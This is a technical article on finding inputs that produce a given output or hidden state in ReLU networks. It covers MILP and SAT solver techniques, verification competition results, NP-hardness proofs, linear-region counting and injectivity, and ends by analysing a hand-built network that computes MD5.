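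The solver can discard more branches if it starts with a good solution. Fischetti and Jo suggest using a fast method such as gradient descent to find one, which the MILP solver then improves. This works for optimisation because any input in the domain is a valid starting point. If the program requires y = 1 exactly, most inputs violate that constraint and can't be used as starting solutions, which is one reason to minimise the distance to the target instead.

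A solver can also split the input range. A single split at x = 0 determines whether each of the two hidden neurons is active in each half, but splitting the range of each of 784 pixels in half would produce 2⁷⁸⁴ pieces. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes PyRAT, a tool that can split the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

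### Learning from a contradiction

SAT solvers handle dead ends differently from basic branch and bound. Suppose the example's two hidden neurons are part of a much larger network, and a solver has fixed 200 ReLUs, including these two, both on, when it finds that the constraints contradict one another. Basic branch and bound would discard this branch and might turn both neurons on again in the next one.

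A solver with conflict-driven clause learning works out which of its choices caused the contradiction. Here only two of the 200 matter, because x and −x can't both be positive. The solver adds the clause "h1 is off or h2 is off" to the problem and goes back to the point where the clause first makes a difference. From then on, turning either neuron on immediately turns the other off. The clause rules out a quarter of all combinations. If the contradiction had depended on all 200 choices, the new clause would exclude little more than the branch that had just failed.

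A MILP solver can use the same clause as the inequality z1 + z2 ≤ 1. When z1 = 1, the inequality forces z2 = 0 and so h2 = 0, which removes the false solution at x = 1. It doesn't remove the false solution at x = 0, where z1 and z2 are both 0.5, because it allows a sum of 1.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, combines clause learning with a procedure that uses approximations of the network to detect contradictions. It came second in the 2025 verification competition and fourth in 2026. α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, uses branch and bound and adds inequalities to tighten the relaxation.

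### Three ways to compute bounds

All of these searches depend on good bounds for the pre-activations. Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. To find the largest possible weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. The smallest possible sum uses the opposite limits. The example program's bounds of −1 and 5 for h1 + h2 − 1 come from this method, and the 5 is loose because the method does not account for h1 and h2 both depending on x.

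Linear bounds keep track of that dependence. The upper side of the triangle relaxation gives h1 ≤ (x + 3)/2 and h2 ≤ (3 − x)/2. When we add these and subtract 1, x cancels:

h1 + h2 − 1 ≤ (x + 3)/2 + (3 − x)/2 − 1 = 2.

This is the true maximum, and finding it took no LP and no split. For the lower bound, h1 ≥ αx holds for any slope α between 0 and 1, and h2 ≥ −βx holds for any β in the same range. Together they give

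h1 + h2 − 1 ≥ (α − β)x − 1.

The bound is −1, which is exact, if α and β are equal, but only −4, at x = −3, if α = 1 and β = 0. Because the bound depends on the slopes, α,β-CROWN adjusts them by gradient ascent. It also uses the constraints from each split, so the bounds tighten as the search goes deeper. Most of the work is matrix arithmetic, which a graphics processor (GPU) does quickly.

The third method solves two LPs for each neuron, one to minimise its pre-activation and one to maximise it, using the relaxed constraints of all the earlier layers. In the example, the LPs also give −1 and 2. In general, LP bounds are at least as tight as linear bounds built from the same triangles, but they take longer to compute.

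Fischetti and Jo kept the 0/1 variables when computing bounds. For each neuron, they removed the other neurons in its layer and all later layers, then solved two small MILPs to find the largest positive and negative parts of the pre-activation. They worked through the layers in order, so each MILP could use the bounds already found for earlier layers. If the solver runs out of time on a MILP, the limit it has proved so far is still a valid bound, though a looser one.

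### Removing neurons before the search

Each neuron shown to be stable by the bounds removes one 0/1 variable from the program. Over the full range of x from −3 to 3, none of the example's three neurons is stable. If x lies between 0.5 and 3, the first neuron is always on and the second always off. The last pre-activation becomes x − 1, which lies between −0.5 and 2, so only the last neuron still needs a 0/1 variable, which leaves two combinations instead of eight.

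One benchmark in the competition, Relusplitter, makes problems harder instead of easier. It takes a network and a question about it, and turns stable neurons into unstable ones. The new network computes exactly the same function, but the question is harder to answer by search.

Several simplifications reduce the number of neurons without changing the network's output for any input in the domain:

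- **Merge duplicates.** If two neurons in a layer have the same weights and bias, one can replace both, with their outgoing weights added together. If the example had a third hidden neuron that also computed ReLU(x) and fed into y with weight 2, we could delete it and raise the weight on h1 from 1 to 3. A neuron computing ReLU(2x) can go too, because its output is always twice ReLU(x).
- **Remove identity neurons.** A neuron that only copies the output of an earlier ReLU does nothing, because that output is never negative and ReLU(h1) = h1. The next layer can read h1 directly.
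- **Drop ReLUs whose pre-activation can't be negative.** A neuron computing ReLU(h1 + h2) is simply h1 + h2, which the next layer's weights can absorb. When all the weights and the bias are non-negative and the inputs come from ReLUs, this is clear without computing any bounds. The example's last neuron doesn't qualify because its bias is −1.
- **Delete neurons that are always off.** Their output is zero, so they contribute nothing to the next layer.

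Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates, but hand-built networks, such as the one that computes MD5, can contain many neurons of these kinds.

If the target is a hidden state, the solver has to check it before merging or deleting neurons in that layer. Two duplicate neurons always have equal outputs, so a target that gives them the values 1 and 2 is unrealisable. So is a target that gives a positive value to a neuron that is always off. Merging or deleting those neurons first would discard the values that show the target is unrealisable. A state can pass this check and still be unrealisable. In the example, the state (1, 1) passes because neither hidden neuron is a duplicate or stable, but no input produces it.

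### Early results: how much bounds helped

Fischetti and Jo measured the effect of tighter bounds using five small digit classifiers with test accuracies between 93% and 96%. For each network they solved 100 problems, each to find the smallest change to an image that would make the network choose a particular wrong digit. They ran CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, on a four-core notebook computer with a limit of 300 seconds per problem.

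| Hidden ReLUs, by layer | Total | Solved with the solver's own bounds | Average time | Solved with tightened bounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 8 | 24 | 100% | 1.0 s | 100% | 0.6 s |
| 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 48 | 97% | 48.2 s | 100% | 7.5 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8 | 46 | 64% | 158.5 s | 100% | 12.1 s |
| 20, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 54 | 24% | 263.0 s | 98% | 43.9 s |
| 20, 20, 10, 10, 10 | 70 | 7% | 290.9 s | 67% | 171.1 s |

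The averages count each unfinished problem as 300 seconds, so they understate the time needed on the harder networks. They also leave out the time spent tightening the bounds. Fischetti and Jo did this once per network, allowing up to five minutes per bound, and reused the results for every problem.

The network with 46 ReLUs was harder than the one with 48, perhaps because its first layer was wider, so the number of ReLUs alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Tightening also made the solver more than ten times faster at feature visualisation, the search for the input that activates a hidden unit most. Two larger networks, with 104 and 186 hidden ReLUs, took an hour or more on the digit-changing problem.

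Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, used MILP on larger networks. They also tightened the bounds in a preliminary step, called presolve, but with less computation. They first used a fast method to bound every neuron, then used slower methods only where a tighter bound could still improve the program. Their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than the previous state of the art at finding the smallest change that alters a label. For one digit classifier, they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 4.38% of the samples they tested, they found an image in that range that the network misclassified, and for the rest they proved that none existed.

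α,β-CROWN still uses this MILP formulation on smaller networks, combined with its own linear bounds. For larger networks, it relies on linear bounds and branch and bound on a GPU.

### What current tools can solve

The best recent evidence on solver performance comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a condition on the output. The tool must either find a permitted input that breaks the condition or prove that none exists, so the possible answers are the same as for an inversion query.

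Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN won against six other tools. Its team had added a method that discards parts of the search region and tightens the bounds during branching. The team said this cut the running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

In 2026 there were thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 of the problems and leaving about 6% undecided. Vibecheck came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third with 2,679. A team at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

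Each problem had its own time limit, about 140 seconds on average. Most tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a GPU with 24 GB of memory. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty, because some problems for the largest network, an image classifier called VGG16, involve changes to only a single pixel.

Results on individual benchmarks vary widely:

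| Benchmark | Network | Permitted inputs | Problems | Decided by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 300 ReLUs, 5 inputs | Part of the input space | 186 | 100% |
| cersyve (control systems) | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, 2 to 6 inputs | The whole input space | 12 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, 3,072 inputs | Small changes to a known image | 200 | 80% |
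| Challenging Certified Training (photographs) | Seven-layer convolutional networks | Small changes to a known image | 60 | 63% |

The first row shows how much the tools have improved. It covers the collision-avoidance networks on which Reluplex took an average of about 2.7 hours per network to prove one safety property. Three tools now solve every problem in the set within the limit of 116 seconds per problem.

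The people who proposed the benchmarks chose the problems partly for their difficulty, so the 6% does not estimate how often a verifier fails on ordinary questions. For CIFAR-100, they removed the images that a simple linear-bound method could settle. The last benchmark in the table deliberately includes problems that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. Before that selection, α,β-CROWN had run out of time on 5% of 60,000 problems from the same six networks, and on 14% of the problems from the hardest network. The six networks had also been specially trained to make such proofs easier.

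SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for an input by gradient descent and, if that fails, tries to prove that none exists using linear bounds without splitting. It found 1,007 inputs that broke the stated condition, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs that no such input exists, compared with 1,982. The stronger tool's advantage was therefore mostly in the proofs. For inversion, this suggests that a solver may add little when an input is easy to find, and much more when the question is whether a hidden state is unreachable.

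Solvers also sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 cases in which NeuralSAT gave an incorrect result or failed to supply an input it reported finding, and one such case for α,β-CROWN. A reported input is easy to check, but the competition doesn't yet require tools to supply proofs when they report that no input exists.

### Why these results don't transfer directly to inversion

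In most verification problems, the solver searches only part of the input space, often a small region around a known input. Inversion usually starts without a known input, so the solver has to search the whole domain. The cersyve verification benchmark does cover a whole domain, but its networks have at most six inputs.

The size of the region determines how many neurons are stable. Over the full domain, all three neurons in the example network are unstable. Suppose we only want to verify a property of the network for x between 1.5 and 2.5. The first neuron is then always on and the second is always off. The last pre-activation lies between 0.5 and 1.5, so the last neuron is always on too. The network therefore reduces to y = x − 1, which leaves the solver nothing to search.

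The same thing happens with images. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights whose absolute values add up to 10, and its pre-activation is 0.8 for a known image. If each pixel runs from 0 to 1 and can change by at most 1/255, the pre-activation can move by at most about 0.04 in either direction, so it stays positive and the neuron is stable. If every pixel can take any value, the pre-activation's range is 10 wide and probably includes both positive and negative values. Wider ranges in the first layer also loosen the bounds in every later layer, so the solver starts with more 0/1 variables and a weaker relaxation.

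Fischetti and Jo's experiment is closer to inversion in this respect because they let every pixel change freely, so the permitted inputs included every possible image. The solver left a third of the problems on the 70-ReLU network unsolved after five minutes. But they were looking for the image closest to a known one, so the solver could discard any branch containing only images farther away than the best found so far. In an inversion query without a known image, the solver can't discard branches this way. The networks are tiny by current standards, but the computer and software are also old, so 70 ReLUs is not evidence of a current limit.

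Inversion also tends to require exact values, while verification usually involves an inequality, such as one label scoring higher than another. Computers round real numbers, so an input that gives y = 1 on paper may give y = 1.0000001 when the network runs. VNN-COMP has a similar difficulty with inputs that only just break a condition. In 2026, the organisers gave full points for an input if its output was within 0.0001 of satisfying the stated constraints, but they didn't count such an input against a tool that claimed to have proved that none existed. Allowing a small range around each target value can avoid some of this trouble in inversion, but then "no input exists" means that no input gives outputs anywhere within those ranges.

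Some features of inversion make the search easier. Bounds computed for the whole domain are valid for every target, so the solver can compute them once and reuse them, as Fischetti and Jo did. A complete hidden state also determines which ReLUs in its own layer are on. If the target is (2, 0), the first neuron must have a pre-activation of 2, and the second must have a pre-activation of zero or less. These constraints are linear and need no 0/1 variables, so the solver only has to search the on/off states of ReLUs in earlier layers. The example has no earlier ReLUs, so a single LP finds x = 2.

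## Why the cost can grow exponentially

Given the activation pattern, meaning which ReLUs are on, a solver can find the input with a single linear program. How long inversion takes therefore depends on how many patterns the network has and how hard it is to find one that leads to the target. A network with few inputs has far fewer patterns than the 2ⁿ combinations of n ReLUs, but the number can still grow exponentially with the number of layers or inputs. Finding the right pattern is also NP-hard, even with one hidden layer, so no known algorithm is fast on every such network.

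### How many patterns can occur

A neuron in the first hidden layer switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero. If the network has two inputs, these points form a line. With d inputs, they form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. The neurons' hyperplanes together divide the input space into the layer's linear regions.

For two inputs, we can bound the number of regions by drawing the lines one at a time. The k-th line crosses each of the k − 1 earlier lines at most once, so they divide it into at most k segments, and each segment splits one existing region in two. Starting from a single region, 100 lines produce at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,051 regions. The same 100 ReLUs have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, or about 10³⁰, so almost none of them occur.

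Serra and Ramalingam (2020), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, use the general formula, which Zaslavsky published in 1975. In d dimensions, m hyperplanes create at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

regions, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For a fixed d, this total grows roughly like mᵈ, which is much slower than 2ᵐ. But if d is at least m, the sum equals 2ᵐ and the formula excludes nothing. For example, a layer of 100 neurons that reads 784 pixels has all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns if its weight vectors are linearly independent and the pixels can take any real value.

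### What depth adds

Within one region of the first layer, the pre-activation of each second-layer neuron is an affine function of the input, so each neuron can cut the region along one hyperplane. This function changes at the region's border, so the same neuron can cut a neighbouring region along a different hyperplane. The maximum number of regions therefore multiplies with each layer. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 neurons has at most 5,051³ regions, or about 1.3 × 10¹¹.

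The example network's hidden layer shows how fast the number can grow. Its two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x, so with different output weights they can compute 1 − 2|x|. This function folds the interval from −1 to 1 in half and stretches it back to full length, so every value strictly between −1 and 1 comes from two inputs. If we feed the result into a second copy of the two neurons, the output has four linear pieces, and with k copies it has 2ᵏ. Twenty copies use only 40 ReLUs but produce 1,048,576 pieces, and the same number of inputs give the output 0.

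The preimage of 0 has over a million members, but finding one of them is easy. We work backwards, solving 1 − 2|x| = 0 to get x = 0.5 or −0.5, and pick one of these as the next target. After twenty such steps, we have an input that maps to 0. A large number of regions therefore makes it slow to find all the inputs, but not necessarily to find one.

Narrow layers have the opposite effect. Serra and Ramalingam describe a bottleneck that depends on how many neurons are on. If only one neuron in a layer is on throughout some region, the layer's output can move only along a line. The next layer, with m neurons, can then cut that region into at most m + 1 pieces, however many inputs the network has. When the number of inputs is close to the number of ReLUs, a shallow network can have more regions than a deep one with the same number of ReLUs.

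### Counting the regions of a given network

The formulas above give the maximum number of regions for an architecture, but two networks with the same architecture can have very different numbers of regions. Hanin and Rolnick have studied the average number, while Serra and Ramalingam estimate the number for a particular trained network.

They start from a MILP like the big-M encoding, in which each combination of 0/1 values that has a solution is a candidate pattern. Since z can be either 0 or 1 when a pre-activation is exactly zero, they count only solutions in which every neuron marked "on" has a positive output. This leaves the five patterns that occur in the example network.

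A solver can list the patterns of a small network one by one. For larger networks, Serra and Ramalingam adapt a method for counting the solutions of SAT formulas. They pick some of the 0/1 variables at random and require an even (or odd) number of them to be 1, which removes about half the patterns. They add more such constraints until no patterns remain. If some patterns usually remain after 20 constraints, the network probably has more than 2¹⁹ patterns, or about half a million. Their algorithm, MIPBound, adds the constraints while the solver is running, so it doesn't need a new run each time. They report that it is considerably faster than exact counting and gives values of a similar order of magnitude.

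It is reasonable to settle for an estimate because counting linear regions exactly is #P-hard, even for networks with a single hidden layer. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) proved this in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* for six definitions of a linear region collected from earlier papers. The example network has five regions under one definition, four under another and three under the rest. A fast algorithm for exact counting under any of the six would also make it possible to count the solutions of any SAT formula quickly.

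The proof relies on a link between ReLUs and graphs. For example, a triangle corresponds to a network with three inputs and three ReLUs, whose pre-activations are x1 − x2, x2 − x3 and x1 − x3. Each region corresponds to one ordering of the inputs, so there are six regions instead of eight. If x1 is greater than x2 and x2 is greater than x3, for instance, then x1 must be greater than x3. For larger graphs, the network likewise has one input per node and one ReLU per edge. Its regions correspond to the ways of giving every edge a direction without creating a cycle, and counting those is already known to be #P-hard.

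With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether the output follows more than one formula is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues also show that, under common assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the number of regions to within an exponential factor.

### Turning a logic formula into a network

None of this proves that finding a single input is hard, since the folding network has a million regions and is easy to invert. The proof comes from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any true/false values satisfy a formula such as

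(p or q or r) and (not p or q or not r) and (p or not q or not r).

Each bracket is a clause with three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. Suppose an input of 1 stands for true and −1 for false. The first clause fails only when p, q and r are all −1. The pre-activation −p − q − r − 2 is then 3 − 2 = 1. Changing any variable to 1 lowers it by 2, so for every other combination it is negative and the ReLU outputs 0. For a negated variable, we reverse the sign of its weight. The whole formula becomes:

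- u1 = ReLU(−p − q − r − 2)
- u2 = ReLU(p − q + r − 2)
- u3 = ReLU(−p + q + r − 2)
- y = u1 + u2 + u3

The output y is the number of clauses that fail, so the preimage of y = 0 is the set of values that satisfy the formula. Setting all three variables to true gives y = 0. Setting q to false and the others to true gives y = 1, because the second clause fails. Three variables allow eight clauses of this kind. If the formula contained all eight, every input would violate exactly one, so y would always be 1 and y = 0 would have no preimage.

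The same translation works for any 3-SAT formula and needs only one ReLU per clause. A fast program for deciding whether some input gives y = 0 could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. 3-SAT is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists.

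*Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* uses this construction to prove that inverting a two-layer network whose inputs are each 1 or −1 is NP-complete. The two layers are one hidden layer and the output layer. The problem is in NP because running the network forward is enough to check a proposed input.

Knowing that a solution exists, as it must when the target is a hidden state recorded from a real input, doesn't help. Suppose a program could find an input within some known polynomial time whenever one exists. We could run it on any formula for that long and check its answer. If the answer was wrong or missing, the formula would have no solution, so we could again solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

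### Making real inputs behave like bits

The construction fails if the inputs can be any real numbers. Setting every variable to 0 makes each pre-activation −2, so y = 0 whatever the formula is. The proof for real inputs therefore uses a longer network and a second output to exclude values between −1 and 1.

The first two layers clip each input to the range from −1 to 1. The third layer contains the clause neurons, along with neurons that compute the positive and negative parts of the clipped inputs, as the hidden layer of the example network does for x. One output counts the failed clauses and has a target of 0. The other adds up the absolute values of the clipped inputs, and its target is the number of inputs. Since no absolute value can exceed 1, the sum reaches this target only if every clipped input is 1 or −1, which makes the problem the same as before.

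This proves that inversion is NP-complete for four-layer networks with real inputs and two outputs. A "yes" answer can be checked using an activation pattern, because a linear program can then find the input. If the domain already limits each input to between −1 and 1, the clipping layers are unnecessary and one hidden layer is enough.

### Approximate answers can be hard too

In practice, an input that almost produces the target is often good enough. *MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) addresses a privacy problem where this matters. A phone computes the first few layers of a network and sends the hidden state to a server, and whoever controls the server might try to reconstruct the input. If the input is a private photograph, an approximate copy can reveal as much as an exact one.

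The proof starts from a stronger result about 3-SAT. Only one of the eight ways to assign a clause's three variables violates it, so random guessing satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. Håstad showed that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that can be fully satisfied from formulas in which no assignment does noticeably better than 7/8. A program that could satisfy nearly all the clauses of any satisfiable formula could tell the two kinds apart, so that task must be hard too.

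The network of Li and colleagues has one output per clause, with a target of 0, and many copies of the absolute value of each input, with a target of 1. If the outputs are close enough to these targets, few clauses fail and most inputs are near 1 or −1. Rounding each input to 1 or −1 then gives an assignment that satisfies well over 7/8 of the clauses. If randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP, it follows that for some fixed error ε, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an input whose outputs match the target to within a root-mean-square error of ε.

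The theorem sets ε at 1/(60B), where B is the limit on how many clauses can contain the same variable. The proof takes B to be at least 10 million, so ε is less than 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is smaller than the rounding errors of single-precision arithmetic for numbers near 1. The theorem shows that allowing some error doesn't automatically make the problem easy, but it leaves open whether a fast algorithm could match every reachable hidden state to within a larger error, such as 1%, that would be close enough for many purposes.

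Li and colleagues also show that approximate inversion requires nearly exponential time in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis is a widely used conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### Can two inputs share a hidden state?

A solver may find one input that produces a hidden state when another input produces the same state. A layer is injective if different inputs always produce different states. The hidden layer of the example network is injective, because (2, 0) can only come from x = 2 and (0, 2) only from x = −2. The network as a whole is not injective, since both inputs give y = 1.

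*Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2024) examines how hard it is to decide whether a single layer is injective. It builds on an earlier criterion by Puthawala and colleagues: a layer with d inputs is injective exactly when, in every region, the neurons that are on include d with linearly independent weight vectors. With fewer than d, the input could move in some direction without changing any of the layer's outputs. If we deleted h2 from the example, no neuron would be on for negative x, so every negative input would give the same hidden state.

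A computer can easily confirm that a given region violates the criterion, but there may be exponentially many regions to search. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether all inputs have different hidden states is coNP-complete, so deciding whether any two inputs share a hidden state is NP-complete.

They also found an algorithm that is fast when the number of inputs, d, is small. It searches for a region with too few independent neurons. At each step, it finds at most d + 1 neurons such that at least one is on at each point still being searched, then tries each neuron in turn. Every choice adds another independent neuron, so after d choices the branch can't contain such a region and the algorithm abandons it. The search therefore examines about (d + 1)ᵈ cases, however many neurons the layer has.

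With five inputs (d = 5), (d + 1)ᵈ is 7,776 cases. For the same five inputs, the previous method could need around mᵈ steps for a layer of m neurons, or 10¹⁵ for 1,000 neurons. For an image with 784 pixels, however, (d + 1)ᵈ has 2,270 digits.

Checking each layer separately is not enough for a deeper network. If every layer is injective, the whole network is too, but a network can also be injective when a later layer isn't, because that layer has to be injective only on the hidden states that inputs can produce. Suppose the next layer after h1 and h2 computes ReLU(h1 − h2) and ReLU(h2 − h1). It maps both (1, 1) and (2, 2) to (0, 0), so it isn't injective. But no input produces (1, 1) or (2, 2). On realisable states, h1 − h2 always equals x, so the layer loses no information.

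### Can any input reach the target?

Froese and colleagues also prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with one hidden layer and one output is surjective, meaning that it can output every real number. A surjective network cannot apply a ReLU in its last layer, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

The hard part is to decide whether the network ever has a positive output, and here the proof again uses a graph. Each edge has a positive or negative weight, and the goal is to divide the nodes into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to more than zero. The network has one input per node. For an edge of weight w between nodes i and j, it computes

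w · (ReLU(xi − xj) + ReLU(xj − xi)),

which is w times the distance between the two inputs, and it adds up these terms for all the edges.

For example, a graph with nodes A, B and C might have edge weights of 2 for AB, −1 for BC and −3 for AC. Separating B from the other two nodes cuts AB and BC, whose weights total 1. If we set B's input to 1 and the others to 0, the network outputs this total. Froese and colleagues show that if no division of the nodes has a positive total, no real-valued input gives a positive output either. Deciding whether a division with a positive total exists is NP-complete.

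This gives a stronger hardness result for inversion than the four-layer construction. All the biases are zero, so multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number. If some input gives a positive output, we can rescale that input to get an output of exactly 1. Deciding whether any input gives y = 1 is therefore NP-hard for networks with real inputs, one hidden layer and a single output.

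Restricting the search to a small region doesn't remove the difficulty. Small regions usually help because they make most neurons stable, but in this network every neuron switches at the origin, so they all stay unstable in any region around it. Froese and colleagues prove that verifying an upper limit on the output remains hard for any set of permitted inputs that contains even a tiny ball.

### Few inputs, many layers

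Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that having few inputs does not make it easy to decide whether a network can reach a positive output, although it does make injectivity easy to check.

The obvious method is to list every linear region and solve a linear program in each. For a network with d inputs, ℓ layers including the output, and at most n neurons per layer, the time grows like n^((ℓ − 1)d). With one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons and five inputs, this is about 10¹⁵. An algorithm like the one for injectivity would confine the exponential growth to a factor that depends only on d. However, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, no such algorithm exists for this problem, and the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d.

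The proof is a reduction from a graph problem. The graph's nodes have k colours, and the task is to choose one node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. The network has only k inputs, one per colour, and each input's value indicates which node of that colour to choose.

To check an edge, the network has to identify a pair of nodes from the sum of two inputs. The node numbers therefore come from a Sidon set, in which no two pairs have the same sum. In the set starting 1, 2, 4, 8, 13, for example, a sum of 5 can only come from nodes 1 and 4, whereas with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 it could also come from 2 and 3. If a suitable group of nodes exists, the network's maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2. Otherwise it is at least 1 lower.

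Depth is a separate source of difficulty. With no limit on the number of layers, deciding whether a network ever has a positive output is NP-hard even if it has only one input. Plotting the output against that input isn't a reliable test, because 40 ReLUs can give the function a million pieces, as in the folding network, and a plot with too few points would miss most of them.

The fast injectivity algorithm also requires a shallow network. Froese and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm for networks with two or more hidden layers can confine the exponential growth to a factor that depends only on the number of inputs.

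### Networks built from logic gates

NP-hardness means that some formulas, and the networks built from them, are hard in the worst case, but a given network could still be easy to invert for almost every target. Some cryptographic functions are designed to be hard to invert for almost every target, and a ReLU network can compute any of them.

The reason is that ReLUs can act as logic gates. If a and b are bits, each 0 or 1, then:

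- NOT a = 1 − a
- a AND b = ReLU(a + b − 1)
- a OR b = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)
- a XOR b = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

Each of these gates needs at most one ReLU. Further ReLUs can carry a bit to a later layer unchanged, because a bit is never negative. Any Boolean circuit can therefore become a ReLU network with at most one ReLU for each of these gates, plus those that carry bits forward.

A one-way function is easy to compute, but if someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding any input that gives it. A circuit for such a function translates directly into a network, so a fast method for inverting the network on binary inputs would also invert the function. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. But hash functions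 such as MD5 were designed to be hard to invert, and researchers have tested some of them with SAT solvers.

The inputs must still be bits. For example, no pair of bits satisfies all four of the clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b", but with a = b = 0.5, every OR gate outputs 1, and so does the AND of all four. A solver that allowed real inputs would return this false solution, much as an input of 0 defeated the first 3-SAT network. We can exclude it by declaring the inputs to be 0/1 variables in the MILP, or by adding an output that reaches its target only when every input is 0 or 1.

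### What the theorems leave open about trained networks

These proofs construct hard networks by choosing weights that encode a formula, a graph or a circuit. Training instead fits weights to data, and none of the theorems implies that trained networks are hard to invert. The theorems also describe how solving time grows with network size, so they don't predict how long it will take to invert a particular network of 300 ReLUs.

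SAT problems can be much easier to solve in practice than in the worst case. For example, Suhail and colleagues' formula for a digit classifier was far too large to try every combination of variable values, but a solver still found solutions.

Li and colleagues' own experiments show that approximate inversion can work on trained networks. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and tried to recover test images from the hidden state after its second convolutional block. Their attack used 500 steps of gradient descent, with a penalty for noisy images. The average structural similarity over 100 images, where 1 means identical, was 0.64 for handwritten digits and 0.76 for photographs of house numbers.

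They then retrained the network with an extra term that pulls the hidden states of different classes closer together without letting them coincide. This cut the average similarity for digits to 0.14, while accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.6%. For house numbers, average similarity fell only to 0.61, and the best reconstruction still scored 0.84. The hardness theorem doesn't guarantee this protection, because it applies to specially built networks. The experiments tested only a few attacks, so another method might recover more from the same hidden states.

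However, success on some trained networks doesn't prove that trained networks are easy in general. The images in that experiment were small, the hidden states came from an early layer, and a similarity of 0.64 is far from an exact solution. Finding a rough match also doesn't show how much computation it takes to prove that a hidden state is unreachable, which requires ruling out every pattern.

If a fast exact method for trained networks exists, it must use some property that the networks in the hardness proofs lack. *Inverting Deep Generative models* shows that random networks have such a property if each layer is sufficiently wider than the one before, in which case they can almost always be inverted in polynomial time. This guarantee does not cover trained networks, because their weights are not random. Classifiers also usually fail the width condition, because they have far fewer outputs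 than inputs.

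## A network that computes the MD5 hash, and where the solvers stalled

In February 2025 the trading firm Jane Street published a neural network as a puzzle, with all its weights, and asked readers to work out what it did. The network takes a string of up to 55 characters and outputs 0 for almost every one. Finding a string that gives a different output is an inversion problem. A university student, called Alex in the firm's account, spent days on it with an integer-programming solver and then a SAT solver, but neither found a solution. The network computes MD5, a hash function that Ronald Rivest designed in 1992 to be hard to invert.

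### Reading the target from the last two layers

Jane Street's original puzzle page included a hint to start with the last two layers. Alex did, and noticed that all the weights were whole numbers. Training almost never produces such weights, so someone had probably built the network by hand. It had about 2,500 linear layers.

The second-to-last layer has 48 neurons, three for each of 16 numbers. Let v be one of these numbers, which the earlier layers compute from the string, and let x be a fixed number stored in the biases. The three neurons compute ReLU(v − x − 1), ReLU(v − x) and ReLU(v − x + 1), and the last layer adds them with weights 1, −2 and 1:

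t = ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

Since v and x are whole numbers, there are three cases:

- If v is less than x, none of the pre-activations is positive, so all three ReLUs output 0 and t = 0.
- If v equals x, the pre-activations are −1, 0 and 1. Only the last ReLU is on, and t = 1.
- If v is greater than x, none of the pre-activations is negative, so the ReLUs change nothing. The sum is (v − x − 1) − 2(v − x) + (v − x + 1), which is 0.

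So t is 1 when v equals x and 0 otherwise. For x = 100, for example, v = 102 gives 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. (The test depends on whole numbers, because v = 100.5 gives t = 0.5.)

The last layer adds up the 16 tests and subtracts 15. The result is 1 if all 16 numbers match their targets, 0 if 15 match, and negative if fewer match. Jane Street shows negative results as 0. Gradient descent is useless here because a test's result t stays at 0 when its number v changes slightly, unless v is already next to its target.

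This makes the first part of the inversion easy, because only one set of 16 numbers gives an output of 1, and anyone can read it from the biases. In the small example network, infinitely many hidden states give y = 1. Each of the 16 numbers is a byte, for a total of 128 bits. The remaining problem is to find a string for which the earlier layers produce those 16 bytes.

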